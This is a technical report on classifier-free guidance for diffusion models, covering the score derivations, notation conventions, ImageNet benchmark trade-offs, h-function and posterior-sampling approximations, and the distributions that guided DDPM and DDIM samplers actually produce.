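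The Gaussian example shows that the subtraction gives the right gradient. Take the noisy sample at x = 3 with noise variance v = 9 and label c = 1, where the clean classifier's gradient was −0.5 and the noise-aware classifier's was +0.073. The two scores are

conditional score = −(3 − 1)/10 = −0.200

unconditional score = −3/11 ≈ −0.273

The difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is +0.073, which is exactly the noise-aware gradient. Both scores are defined at noise variance 9, so their difference is too. This avoids the problem of applying a clean classifier to noisy samples.

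With γ = 3, or w = 2, the guided score is 3 · (−0.200) − 2 · (−0.273) ≈ −0.055. The expected finished sample, x + v · score, is 0.55 without the label, 1.2 with it, and 2.5 with the guided score. The guided value overshoots the label's value of 1 because the label 1 is most probable for finished samples at 2. A finished sample's most likely label is half its value. Guidance favours samples that distinguish the label from other labels, and these samples need not be typical of that label.

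The same formula determines how errors in the learned scores affect the guided score. Suppose the unconditional estimate is too low by 0.01 and the conditional estimate is exact. At w = 2, the guided score is then too high by 0.02, and the predicted finished sample is off by 0.18. If both estimates are too low by 0.01, the guided score is also too low by 0.01. Errors shared by both estimates therefore keep their size, while an error in only one of them grows with the guidance strength. Using one network for both estimates may help if it makes similar mistakes with and without the label.

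### Different names for the same scale

Papers use different conventions for guidance strength, and the letter w has two meanings. *I²G* (2025) uses Ho and Salimans's formula, in which w = 0 gives plain conditional sampling. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) and *P-Guide* (2026) use w for what this report calls γ, so w = 1 gives plain conditional sampling. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2026) writes γ as s, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol use s for the factor that multiplies a classifier's gradient.

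| Notation | Guided score | Plain conditional sampling | Conversion | Same as γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | unconditional + γ · (conditional − unconditional) | γ = 1 | – | γ = 3 |
| w, Ho and Salimans | (1 + w) · conditional − w · unconditional | w = 0 | γ = 1 + w | w = 2 |
| w, *Simplex Diffusion Models* | as for γ | w = 1 | γ = w | w = 3 |
| s, Buchanan and colleagues | as for γ | s = 1 | γ = s | s = 3 |
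| s, Dhariwal and Nichol, unconditional base model | unconditional + s · classifier gradient | s = 1 | γ = s | s = 3 |
| s, Dhariwal and Nichol, conditional base model | conditional + s · classifier gradient | s = 0 | γ = 1 + s | s = 2 |

Most authors call plain conditional sampling "unguided", but Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, calls any model that receives a label "guided". "Unguided" in that book therefore means unconditional sampling, or λ = 0, where λ is Lu's symbol for γ.

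### The trade-off on ImageNet

Ho and Salimans tested the method on ImageNet at 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels. They reused the architectures and settings of Dhariwal and Nichol, which had been chosen for classifier guidance. They computed FID and Inception Score (IS) from 50,000 samples for each value of w between 0 and 4. The table gives part of their results, with p_uncond = 0.1 for the smaller images and 256 sampling steps for the larger ones.

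| w | γ | FID, 64 pixels | IS, 64 pixels | FID, 128 pixels | IS, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The Inception Score rises all the way to w = 4. FID improves at first, is best at w = 0.1 for the smaller images and 0.3 for the larger ones, and then gets steadily worse. The paper's text says that FID decreases over this later range, but its tables show it increasing. The rise in FID probably reflects a loss of variety, which the Inception Score can miss. The sample images are consistent with this, since they look more alike with stronger guidance, though individually more convincing. At w = 3 their colours are also saturated.

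If the scores were exact, sampling at w = 0 would reproduce the real distribution, and FID would be best there. A little guidance improves FID, so the unguided samples must have been off, and guidance compensates for some of the error. The larger images had the worse unguided FID and improved more. Guidance also improves FID in a later model, the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2. According to Buchanan and colleagues, its FID on ImageNet falls from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at γ = 1.5.

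At 128 pixels, CFG reached a best FID of 2.43, better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier in about the same number of steps. Going from 256 to 1024 steps did not improve CFG's best FID. But each CFG step runs the diffusion model twice, so Ho and Salimans regard their 128-step setting as the fair comparison for speed. The best FID there was 3.02, slightly worse than with the classifier. The two methods therefore produced about the same quality for a given amount of computation, although CFG used no classifier gradient and ran with settings chosen for classifier guidance.

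### How much unconditional training is enough

Ho and Salimans trained three versions of the 64-pixel model, with p_uncond at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The best FIDs were 1.55, 1.62 and 1.91, respectively. Comparing the models at equal w is misleading because guidance affects the model with p_uncond = 0.5 less. At w = 1, that model has a better FID than the model with 0.1 (9.13 against 12.60) but a much lower Inception Score (131 against 170). At nearly equal Inception Scores, the model with 0.1 has the better FID (3.03 against 4.34). It reaches an Inception Score of 92.8 at w = 0.3, while the model with 0.5 reaches 93.0 at w = 0.5. The models with 0.1 and 0.2 performed about equally well.

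Ho and Salimans conclude that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity, much as Dhariwal and Nichol had found that a small classifier is enough. Low dropout rates became customary, with Lu giving 10–20% as typical and Phunyaphibarn and colleagues 5–20%.

However, this may be too little for models adapted from an existing one. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues studied several models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, to accept new conditions such as a reference image or a camera position. They found that, given the null label, these models produced much poorer images than Stable Diffusion itself. They attribute this to the low dropout rate and the difficulty of learning the broader unconditional distribution, especially when training data are limited or the model has gone through several rounds of fine-tuning.

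The remedy is to take the unconditional prediction from the original model, without changing any weights. For Versatile Diffusion, which makes variations of a given image, this lowered the FID from 8.38 to 6.68. For Zero-1-to-3, which shows an object from a new angle, it lowered the perceptual distance from the correct view from 0.182 to 0.163. Using PixArt-α, an unrelated model with a different architecture, for the unconditional prediction lowered Versatile Diffusion's FID further, to 6.29. The improvement is consistent with the fact that guidance magnifies errors that only the unconditional estimate contains. However, the two predictions now come from models of different data, so their difference is no longer the label gradient of a single joint distribution, as the derivation assumes.

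### What the method gains and gives up

CFG needs no second model and accepts any condition that the diffusion model can take as input. This is a large advantage for text, because a classifier usually assigns probabilities to a fixed list of labels, and nobody can list every sentence a user might type. CFG needs no such list because it compares the network's predictions with and without the sentence instead of computing the sentence's probability.

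Lu adds that CFG gives much better images in practice, and explains that a classifier can ignore most of the image and still get the label right, while a conditional diffusion model has to account for the whole image. With exact networks the two guidance terms are equal, so the difference must come from errors in the trained networks. Lu's account of those errors is plausible, and it fits the evidence that an accurate classifier can have a useless gradient.

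CFG can only guide sampling toward a target that the diffusion model learned as a label. Suppose a user wants the main object to cover a particular set of pixels. With guidance by an external gradient, the user can write a function that measures the overlap and differentiate it. CFG can't use such a function, so unless the model was trained with positions as a condition, the user can only describe the position in words and rely on what the network learned from captions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video research, also notes that CFG needs a model trained with label dropout, whereas guidance by an external objective can impose constraints that the training data never contained.

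CFG can also require more computation than classifier guidance. It runs the full diffusion model twice at every step, whereas a classifier can be much smaller than the diffusion model, as Dhariwal and Nichol's was. Ho and Salimans suggested feeding in the label only in the network's late layers, so that both evaluations could share the earlier ones. *P-Guide* still describes the doubled computation as an obstacle to real-time use and aims to get the same effect from a single evaluation, while *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) aims to build guidance into the weights during training.

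### Use in 2025 and 2026

CFG is now the usual way to guide a diffusion model. *P-Guide* calls it the dominant technique and lists Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX among the systems that use it, along with older ones such as Imagen and DALL·E 2. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) and Phunyaphibarn and colleagues both call it the de facto technique. All three papers are about guidance or closely related methods, so they may overstate CFG's importance, but its use in other fields supports their claim that it is widely used. *Simplex Diffusion Models* applies label dropout and CFG to discrete tokens, and *Improving Bayesian Optimization via Training-Aware Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) uses them to search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. CFG is also used outside diffusion, in the autoregressive image generators studied in *Demystifying Classifier-Free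 Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026).

*Frozen by the Mean* (2026), a paper on video generation, sorts the many proposed modifications of CFG into methods that change the unconditional prediction, split the guidance term into directions, weight its spatial frequencies, adjust its strength or reuse earlier predictions. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin, 2026) compares eight modifications with plain CFG and with no guidance on two recent text-to-image models. One of its benchmarks, GenEval, checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions.

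| Model | γ used for CFG | GenEval, no guidance | GenEval, CFG | Text rendering, no guidance | Text rendering, CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4 | 0.367 | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.443 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base | 7 | 0.346 | 0.786 | 0.177 | 0.736 |

Without guidance, both models could usually draw a single requested object, with scores of 0.77 and 0.80, but they mostly failed when a prompt combined several requirements. For example, guidance raised FLUX's score from 0.09 to 0.63 on prompts that give different colours to different objects. None of the eight modifications consistently beat plain CFG. The modification with the highest GenEval score on Stable Diffusion, 0.715, scored 0.762 on FLUX, below plain CFG.

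Sergievskii and colleagues tested only two models and chose the guidance scales by looking at sample images, but the difference between results with and without guidance is far larger than their estimated uncertainty. Their benchmarks measure how well a picture fits its prompt, which guidance is meant to improve, but do not measure variety. Both guidance scales are also far above the 1.1 and 1.3 that gave Ho and Salimans their best FIDs.

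## The guidance term that an objective exactly requires

Text-to-image models commonly use guidance scales γ of 4 or 7, but the derivations from Bayes' rule only cover γ = 1. Larger scales are often explained as sampling from a tilted distribution, proportional to p(x) · p(c|x)^γ, in which finished samples that clearly show the label are more frequent. We can check this explanation by starting from a target distribution and deriving the guidance term it requires.

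### From the target to the term

Let W(x_0) be a weight that determines how much more or less often the finished sample x_0 should appear than under the base model. It could be a label probability, the exponential of a quality rating, or 1 for images that meet a constraint and 0 for the rest. The target density is p(x_0) · W(x_0) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes it integrate to one.

To sample from this target, a diffusion sampler needs the score of its noisy samples. In the units where noise of variance v is added to an unshrunk x_0, their density is

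q_t(x) = (1/Z) · ∫ p(x_0) · W(x_0) · N(x; x_0, v) dx_0

where N(x; x_0, v) is the density at x of a Gaussian centred on x_0. The product p(x_0) · N(x; x_0, v) is the joint density of the finished and the noisy sample, so it also equals p_t(x) · p(x_0|x_t = x). The factor p_t(x) can come out of the integral, which leaves the average weight of the finished samples compatible with x:

q_t(x) = p_t(x) · h_t(x) / Z, with h_t(x) = E[W(x_0) | x_t = x]

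Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇ log q_t(x) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x)

The exact guidance term is therefore the gradient of log h_t, where h_t is called the h-function. The weight W doesn't have to be differentiable. Even if W jumps from 0 to 1, averaging over the compatible finished samples makes h_t smooth at every positive noise level.

For plain label conditioning, W(x_0) = p(c|x_0), and h_t(x) is the averaged label probability p_t(c|x) that a noise-aware classifier learns. Guidance with γ = 1 is then exact, apart from errors due to the networks and the finite step size.

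### Doob's transform and the value function

This construction is known in probability theory as Doob's h-transform. In its usual single-step form, it multiplies the base model's probability of moving from x_t to x_{t−1} by h_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) / h_t(x_t). Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' derivation of classifier guidance uses the same step, with the label probability in place of the h-function. The new step probabilities add up to one only if h_t(x_t) equals the average of h_{t−1} over the base model's next step, so every h-function has this averaging property.

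The single-step version also works for data without gradients. *D-DOIT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models that fill in masked tokens, and proves that the finished samples follow the reweighted distribution exactly when the true h-function is used. It notes that this guarantee does not carry over to the practical sampler, which has to estimate the h-function.

Control theory arrives at the same function from a different problem. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, look for the distribution q that maximises

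average reward under q − α · KL(q ‖ p)

where the KL divergence measures how far q departs from the base model's distribution p, and α sets the price of departing. The solution is proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) for a reward r, so W = exp(r/α). They call α · log h_t the soft value function, because it measures the reward that a noisy sample can be expected to lead to. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) explains why the penalty matters: maximising the reward alone can severely reduce the fidelity and diversity of the samples.

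With r = log p(c|x) and α = 1/γ, the solution is the tilted distribution. A larger γ reduces the penalty for departing from the base model to fit the label. The objective is clear, but its guidance term has to come from its own h-function.

### Why multiplying the term is not enough

The weight for the tilted distribution is p(c|x_0)^γ. Its exact guidance term and the term that guidance actually supplies are

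exact: ∇ log E[p(c|x_0)^γ | x_t]

guided: γ · ∇ log E[p(c|x_0) | x_t]

The exact term raises each finished sample's label probability to the power γ and then averages, while guidance averages first and then raises the result to the power γ. Suppose half of the compatible finished samples have a label probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. With γ = 3, the average of the cubes is 0.365, but the cube of the average is 0.125. The two agree if all compatible finished samples have the same label probability, as they do once the noise is gone.

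Bradley and Nakkiran make the same point in terms of densities. Combining the noisy densities with powers γ and 1 − γ gives a different result from combining the clean densities with those powers and then adding noise. In their Gaussian example, the label c is drawn from N(0, 1) and the finished sample from N(c, 1). For c = 0 and γ = 3, the tilted distribution is N(0, ½), so after adding noise of variance v the exact total score is −x/(½ + v), while the guided score is −3x/(1 + v) + 2x/(2 + v).

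| Noise variance v | Exact total score | Guided total score | Guided term relative to exact term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2x | −2x | 1 |
| 1 | −0.667x | −0.833x | 1.5 |
| 9 | −0.105x | −0.118x | 1.9 |

At v = 9, the guidance term is almost twice as large as it should be, and the total scores look similar only because the unconditional score makes up most of both. In this example, the guidance term approaches (γ + 1)/2 times its correct size at high noise, which is 2 times for γ = 3 and 4 times for γ = 7. The guided sampler's score is correct at the very end, but the sampler has followed the wrong scores until then, so it ends with a different distribution.

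The mismatch is worse when labels are clear-cut. Bradley and Nakkiran also consider two equally common labels whose finished samples follow the well-separated distributions N(−μ, 1) and N(μ, 1). With μ = 5, almost every finished sample has a label probability very close to 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes almost nothing. The tilted distribution is therefore nearly the same as the conditional distribution, and the exact guidance term is nearly the same for every γ ≥ 1.

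But a noisy sample at 0 with noise variance 24 could have come from either cluster. For the right-hand label, the exact guidance term there is 0.2, which puts the expected finished sample at 4.8, close to the centre of the cluster. Guidance with γ = 3 uses 0.6 instead, which puts it at 14.4. Photographs of distinct objects are probably closer to this case than to the single Gaussian, since a clear picture of a corgi leaves little doubt about its label. For such labels, the tilted distribution poorly explains what a large guidance scale does.

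*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that the scaled term in CFG lowers the average of 1/p(c|x) compared with plain conditional sampling, for very general data, when the scores are exact and the random steps are very small. Rare failures dominate this average, because a sample with a label probability of 0.001 counts as much as a thousand samples with probability 1. The result therefore fits the observation that guidance removes samples that don't show the label. It doesn't identify the distribution of the samples or imply that other measures of quality improve.

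### Evaluating the objective at the expected finished sample

For most objectives other than a label, no ready-made network supplies h_t. The h-function averages over all the finished samples compatible with x_t, and a diffusion model directly provides only their mean. A popular shortcut is to evaluate the weight at this mean:

E[W(x_0) | x_t] ≈ W(E[x_0 | x_t])

The sampler then differentiates the logarithm of the right-hand side with respect to x_t, which requires differentiating through the diffusion network. Chung and colleagues introduced this method as diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), mainly for inverse problems such as reconstructing an image from a blurred or incomplete measurement. DPS needs no further training and works with any differentiable objective that can be evaluated on clean samples.

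In the Gaussian example, take a noisy sample at x = 3 with noise variance 9, label c = 1 and γ = 1. The expected finished sample is 6/11 ≈ 0.545, and the clean classifier's gradient there is 1 − 0.545/2 = 0.727. Moving x by one unit moves the expected finished sample by 2/11, so the shortcut gives a guidance term of 0.727 · 2/11 = 0.132. This is 1.8 times the true term of 0.073, but much closer to it than the −0.5 from applying the clean classifier directly to the noisy sample. The shortcut overstates how much the noisy sample reveals about the label because it treats the finished sample as known.

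Papers disagree about how much this bias matters. *DAISI* (2025), a paper on data assimilation, acknowledges the bias but says the approximation works well in many inverse problems. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) identifies the approximation of this term as the main source of sampling error. According to *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025), Chung and colleagues defended DPS with an upper bound on its error, but later work found a large lower bound. The paper argues that DPS is closer to maximising the posterior, which means looking for a single highly probable image, than to sampling from it.

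Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, derive an exact formula for the bias. They follow the densities p_t(x) · W(E[x_0|x_t = x]), which start as pure noise and end at the correct target. A sampler that uses the gradients of their logarithms does not stay on this path, because the densities also change through a reweighting term that the sampler leaves out. For the true h-function this term is zero. For DPS in one dimension with W = exp(R), it is proportional, up to a constant that does not depend on x, to

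(variance of the compatible finished samples)² · (R″ + R′²)

evaluated at the expected finished sample. Since R″ + R′² equals W″/W, the term vanishes when W is a straight line. This agrees with *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026), which finds that the shortcut is exact only for likelihoods of this form. For other weights the omitted factors accumulate along the path.

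In a two-dimensional example with two clusters and a constraint that favours points near a line, about half the samples from the true target fall in each cluster. DPS put about 99% of its samples in the cluster nearer the line. It also moved the samples within each cluster too close to the line. In a case like this, every individual sample could look acceptable, and the error would show up only in the proportions.

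Porteous and colleagues also explain why DPS becomes unstable when the measurement is nearly noise-free. The usual DPS guidance schedule cancels the step size, so taking smaller steps does not shrink the guidance update. Users often avoid the resulting oscillations by switching guidance off early, but this introduces a second bias.

### Why the raw gradient damages samples

An even simpler option is to add the gradient of the objective at the noisy sample itself. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can damage the structure of the samples even when the objective is linear. The paper assumes that the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, a simple stand-in for the regularities of real images. In its example, the objective is f(x) = g · x, where g is perpendicular to that subspace. The diffusion model's score pulls samples towards the subspace,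 while the raw gradient pushes them away. The finished samples remain off the subspace by an average amount proportional to g.

The h-function explains this failure. Every point in the subspace has f(x) = 0, so any weight based on f is constant on the data. This makes h_t constant and the exact guidance term zero. The raw gradient, however, reflects differences between images that the base model would never generate.

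Guo and colleagues instead use the gradient of −(y − g · E[x_0|x_t])² with respect to x_t, where y is a target value for the objective. This keeps the guidance term inside the subspace, however the data are distributed on it. The derivative of the expected finished sample with respect to x_t is the covariance of the compatible finished samples divided by v. Those samples have no variance outside the subspace, so multiplying g by this matrix removes any part that points out of the subspace. DPS differentiates through the same expected finished sample, so its guidance term also stays inside the subspace.

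For Gaussian data and a noisy measurement of a linear objective, the DPS term is exact if its strength is 1/(2s²), where s² is the variance of the measurement given x_t. The label in the Gaussian example is such a measurement, and its variance given x_t is 10/11 at v = 9. DPS instead uses ½, the variance of the label given the finished sample, which accounts for the whole difference between its value of 0.132 and the exact value of 0.073.

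They also relate guidance to optimisation. Their algorithm generates a batch of samples, computes the objective's gradient at the batch mean, uses it to guide the next batch, and repeats. For a smooth concave objective and a diffusion model with a linear score, the mean of the samples approaches the point in the subspace that maximises

f(x) − (λ/2) · (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the training data. The penalty is largest in directions where the training data vary little. It is also what the KL term of the control problem becomes when a Gaussian may shift its mean but not change its shape, with λ in the role of α.

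The theorem requires λ to exceed a bound set by the curvature of f, so the penalty can't be made arbitrarily small and guidance alone generally stops short of the objective's maximum. Guo and colleagues prove that retraining the diffusion model on its own guided samples removes this limit. In a simulation with 16-dimensional data in a 64-dimensional space, guidance alone levelled off below the maximum, while guidance with retraining reached it. A linear score can only represent Gaussian data, so the theorem doesn't establish the same formula for image models. However, an experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an artificial reward showed a similar trade-off, in which stronger guidance gave a higher final reward and the images became more abstract as the reward rose.

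### Estimating the average from a few samples

A more direct approach is to draw finished samples compatible with x_t and average their weights. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting a gradient from such samples. The plug-in estimator differentiates the logarithm of the average weight through the sampling process. This takes a lot of computation and requires both the process and the reward to be differentiable. The REINFORCE estimator, from reinforcement learning, doesn't differentiate the reward but needs the gradient of the log-probability of each finished sample given x_t.

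*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyses the plug-in estimator when it uses only a few samples. Suppose the base distribution is N(0, 1) and the weight is exp(−(x − a)²), which favours points near a. The exact target has its mean two-thirds of the way to a and a variance of 0.33. By their formulas, guidance from one compatible sample per step moves the mean 1.08 times the distance to a, slightly past the point of highest reward, and shrinks the variance to 0.14. The cause is similar to that of the error in DPS: one sample gives no information about the spread of possible outcomes, so the guidance is too strong. Using k samples changes the result by at most a multiple of √log k, so adding samples is an inefficient fix.

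They propose weakening the reward while the noise is high. For a reward of −λ(x − a)², the corrected strength is

λ / (1 + 2λ · variance of the compatible finished samples)

This is exact for Gaussian data that vary equally in all directions. At v = 9 in the label example, it divides the DPS term of 0.132 by 1.82 and recovers the correct 0.073. For images the variance is unknown, and the user has to tune it.

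They tested the correction on the text-to-image model FLUX.1. When the reward was blueness, uncorrected guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while corrected guidance kept the fur orange and turned the fox's sweater and the background blue. They report that the correction matched or beat using eight samples, with an eighth of the computation per step. This comparison relies largely on example images, but it fits their Gaussian analysis.

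The correction does not help a sampler choose between distant clusters. Dandapanthula and Boffi take two equally common, well-separated clusters and subtract a fixed amount R from the reward everywhere on the left. The exact method puts a share 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) of the samples on the right. The plug-in estimator leaves the share at one half for any finite k, because the reward is flat on both sides and gives no gradient. Generating n samples and keeping the one with the highest reward raises the share to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which isn't exact either. For λR = 1, the correct share is 73%, but keeping the best of four samples gives 94%.

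### Learning the h-function

The average can also be learned in advance. Uehara and colleagues describe a regression in which the base model generates many complete runs and a network learns to predict the final weight W(x_0) from each intermediate x_t. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the conditional mean, which is h_t. A second method uses the averaging property and trains the network to predict its own estimate at the next, less noisy step, which is the same idea as Q-learning in reinforcement learning.

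Jiao and colleagues instead train a second diffusion model on the original data, multiplying each example's squared error by its reward r(x_0), which must be positive. This model learns the score of the data reweighted by r. Subtracting the original score from it gives exactly ∇ log h_t for W = r. The method doesn't require differentiating the reward, or generating complete runs during training.

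The user can change the strength w of this term without retraining. They prove that, with exact scores and very small random steps, guidance with any positive w gives an expected reward at least as high as sampling without guidance from the same starting noise. However, only w = 1 gives exact samples from the reweighted distribution. Other values have the same problem as γ, since multiplying ∇ log h_t by w does not give the term for W^w. Both methods require new training for each objective, which DPS avoids.

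### Correcting samples by weighted resampling

A sampler can also keep an inaccurate guidance term and correct the population of samples afterwards. Wu and colleagues, among others, combine diffusion with sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that runs many samples in parallel and reweights them. In the version that Uehara and colleagues describe, each step works as follows:

1. Move every sample one denoising step, with or without guidance.
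2. Multiply its weight by the base model's probability of that move times the new estimate of h, divided by the probability with which the sampler made the move times the old estimate of h.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new population from the current one in proportion to the weights, and reset the weights to be equal.

Over a complete run, each intermediate estimate of h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. Only the final weight W(x_0) and the correction for the sampler's own moves remain. With enough samples, the population therefore approaches the target even if the estimates of h are poor, though poor estimates require more samples.

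Porteous and colleagues mention that Skreta and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reweighting to correct guided diffusion. For classifier-free guidance, the required correction follows from the averaging property. Let C be the label probability p_t(c|x) and g the gradient of its logarithm. In a small unguided DDPM step that lowers the noise variance by δ, C changes at random but stays the same on average, and its relative change has variance |g|² · δ. Raising C to the power γ turns these balanced changes into an average gain of ½ · γ(γ − 1) · |g|² · δ. So C^γ lacks the averaging property and can't be the h-function for the tilted distribution. To correct a sampler that uses it anyway, each guided step has to multiply the sample's weight by

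exp(½ · γ(γ − 1) · |g|² · δ)

At γ = 1 this factor is 1 and no correction is needed. The coefficient of |g|² · δ is 6 at γ = 4 and 21 at γ = 7. For images, |g|² is a sum over all pixels, so the weights probably become very uneven at the scales people use, and a few samples would then represent the whole population.

Uehara and colleagues warn that this collapse, in which one batch contains many copies of the same sample, is especially likely when α is small and the reward counts heavily. For that case they recommend a different method, which generates several candidates for each sample's next step and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. This selection happens separately for each sample, so copies of one sample can't fill the batch. Neither method needs the gradient of the objective, so both can be used with objectives such as a physics simulation of how well a molecule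 binds to a protein.

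## What distribution guided sampling produces

At every noise level, the guided score is the gradient of the logarithm of p_t(x|c)^γ · p_t(x)^(1−γ). At zero noise, this product is the tilted distribution, up to a constant. At higher noise levels, it is generally not a noised version of the tilted distribution, so guidance need not sample that distribution, although many papers infer from the zero-noise case that it does. Du and colleagues pointed out this mismatch in 2023, and Bradley and Nakkiran complain that much of the literature still ignores it.

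### An exact solution for Gaussian data

In the Gaussian example, with the label c drawn from N(0, 1) and the finished sample from N(c, 1), Bradley and Nakkiran solve for the output of both samplers. For c = 0 the guided score is −k · x, with

k = γ/(1 + v) − (γ − 1)/(2 + v)

A small DDIM step multiplies x by 1 − kδ/2. Multiplying these factors together, from a high noise variance v down to zero, gives

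finished x = initial x · √( 2^(1−γ) / ((1 + v)^γ · (2 + v)^(1−γ)) )

For large v, the denominator is close to v, which is also the variance of the initial samples. The two cancel, and the finished samples have variance 2^(1−γ).

A small DDPM step moves the sample twice as far as a DDIM step and adds fresh noise, so it changes the variance V to (1 − 2kδ) · V + δ. Applying this rule until the noise level reaches zero gives a final variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ)) / (2γ − 1), whereas the tilted distribution has variance 2/(γ + 1).

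| γ | Tilted distribution | DDPM output | DDIM output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3875 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.154 | 0.016 |

DDPM and DDIM both produce narrower distributions than the tilted one, and DDIM's is much narrower than DDPM's. DDIM's variance at γ = 3 equals the tilted distribution's variance at γ = 7. Bradley and Nakkiran remark that for large γ the DDPM variance is about twice the tilted variance, but their formulas give about half the tilted variance.

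Guidance also shifts the mean if the label isn't zero. Solving the same equations for c = 1 and γ = 3 gives N(1.5, 0.5) for the tilted distribution, N(1.75, 0.3875) for DDPM and N(2, 0.25) for DDIM. Real samples with this label follow N(1, 1), so about 98% of the DDIM samples lie above their mean of 1.

DDIM and DDPM produce different distributions even when they use the same guided score, with no learning error and infinitely small steps. Guidance causes the Langevin part of a DDPM step to change the distribution, which it would otherwise leave unchanged. DDIM's samples are narrower than the noisy density p_t(x|c)^γ · p_t(x)^(1−γ), and the Langevin part of DDPM counteracts this narrowing. The choice of sampler, usually a matter of speed, therefore also affects the distribution a user gets for a given γ.

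### Clusters

Guided samples do not generally follow a tilted distribution, even with another exponent, though a suitable exponent exists for each sampler in the Gaussian example with c = 0. Bradley and Nakkiran's counterexample uses two well-separated clusters, here N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1). The tilted distribution for the left label stays close to N(−3, 1) at any ordinary γ.

This case could not be solved by hand, so both samplers were run with exact scores. Both outputs had a shifted mean, and the DDIM output was also skewed, so it was no longer Gaussian. The oversized guidance term at high noise caused both the shift and the skew.

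Although the samplers differ this much in theory, their outputs look alike on images. In a third example with three clusters in a row and γ = 3, Bradley and Nakkiran found that the two outputs became more similar when the clusters were wider. They suggest that many overlapping classes may make the difference hard to see in practice, but they leave the question open.

### Denoising and sharpening in turn

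For the random sampler there is an exact description of what each step does, if not of where the steps lead. A predictor-corrector method alternates between a denoising step and one or more Langevin steps at the new noise level. Bradley and Nakkiran prove that guided DDPM sampling is a method of this kind when the steps are very small. Write s_c and s_u for the conditional and unconditional scores. Subtracting an ordinary conditional DDIM step from a guided DDPM step leaves the fresh noise √δ · z and the push

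δ · (γ · s_c + (1 − γ) · s_u) − (δ/2) · s_c = (δ/2) · ((2γ − 1) · s_c + (2 − 2γ) · s_u)

The two weights on the right add up to one, so the expression in brackets is the guided score for a scale of 2γ − 1. At γ = 3, guided DDPM denoises towards the plain conditional distribution and, after each step, makes one Langevin move towards a noisy tilted density with scale 5. At γ = 7, that scale is 13.

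This accounts for most of the extra narrowing in the Gaussian example. For label 1, the tilted distribution with scale 5 is N(1.67, 0.33), fairly close to the DDPM output of N(1.75, 0.39). For large γ, the variances of the DDPM output and the tilted distribution at scale 2γ − 1 both approach 1/γ. The match isn't exact because one small Langevin step per noise level is too little for the samples to converge.

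On Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, Bradley and Nakkiran compared 200 guided DDPM steps at scale γ with 100 pairs of a DDIM step and a Langevin step at scale 2γ − 1. The two methods seemed to guide the images about equally strongly. Extra Langevin steps tended to improve overall image quality, while a larger scale tended to improve the fit to the prompt. With enough Langevin steps, some images were good even at γ = 1. Bradley and Nakkiran judged the images by eye and present the results as a sanity check. The theorem doesn't cover the deterministic sampler, which they describe as more common.

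### What deterministic sampling adds to the tilted distribution

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the output of the deterministic sampler for general data. Let g = s_c − s_u, the gradient of log p_t(c|x). In the units where noise of variance v is added to an unshrunk sample, the density of the finished samples is proportional to

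p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) · exp( −½ · γ(γ − 1) · ∫ |g|² dv )

The integral runs over all noise levels along the sampler's path to x. For γ above 1, the last factor makes x less likely if the conditional and unconditional scores differed greatly along that path.

The sampler uses the scores of a sequence of noisy densities. As with DPS, these densities change partly through a reweighting term that the sampler leaves out. Here the rate of reweighting is set by ½ · γ(γ − 1) · |g|² relative to its average, and the error from omitting it accumulates along the path. Weighted resampling corrects for this omission.

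We can check this on the Gaussian example with c = 0 and γ = 3, where the tilted density is proportional to exp(−x²). The difference between the scores is −x/((1 + v)(2 + v)), and integrating its square along the DDIM path to x gives x²/3. Multiplying by ½ · 3 · 2 gives x², so the extra factor is also exp(−x²). The product is exp(−2x²), a Gaussian with variance 0.25, which matches the direct solution.

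The formula assumes exact scores and a well-behaved flow, and it gives the density at a noise level just above zero. Evaluating that density at a single x requires retracing the whole sampling path, so the formula isn't a closed form.

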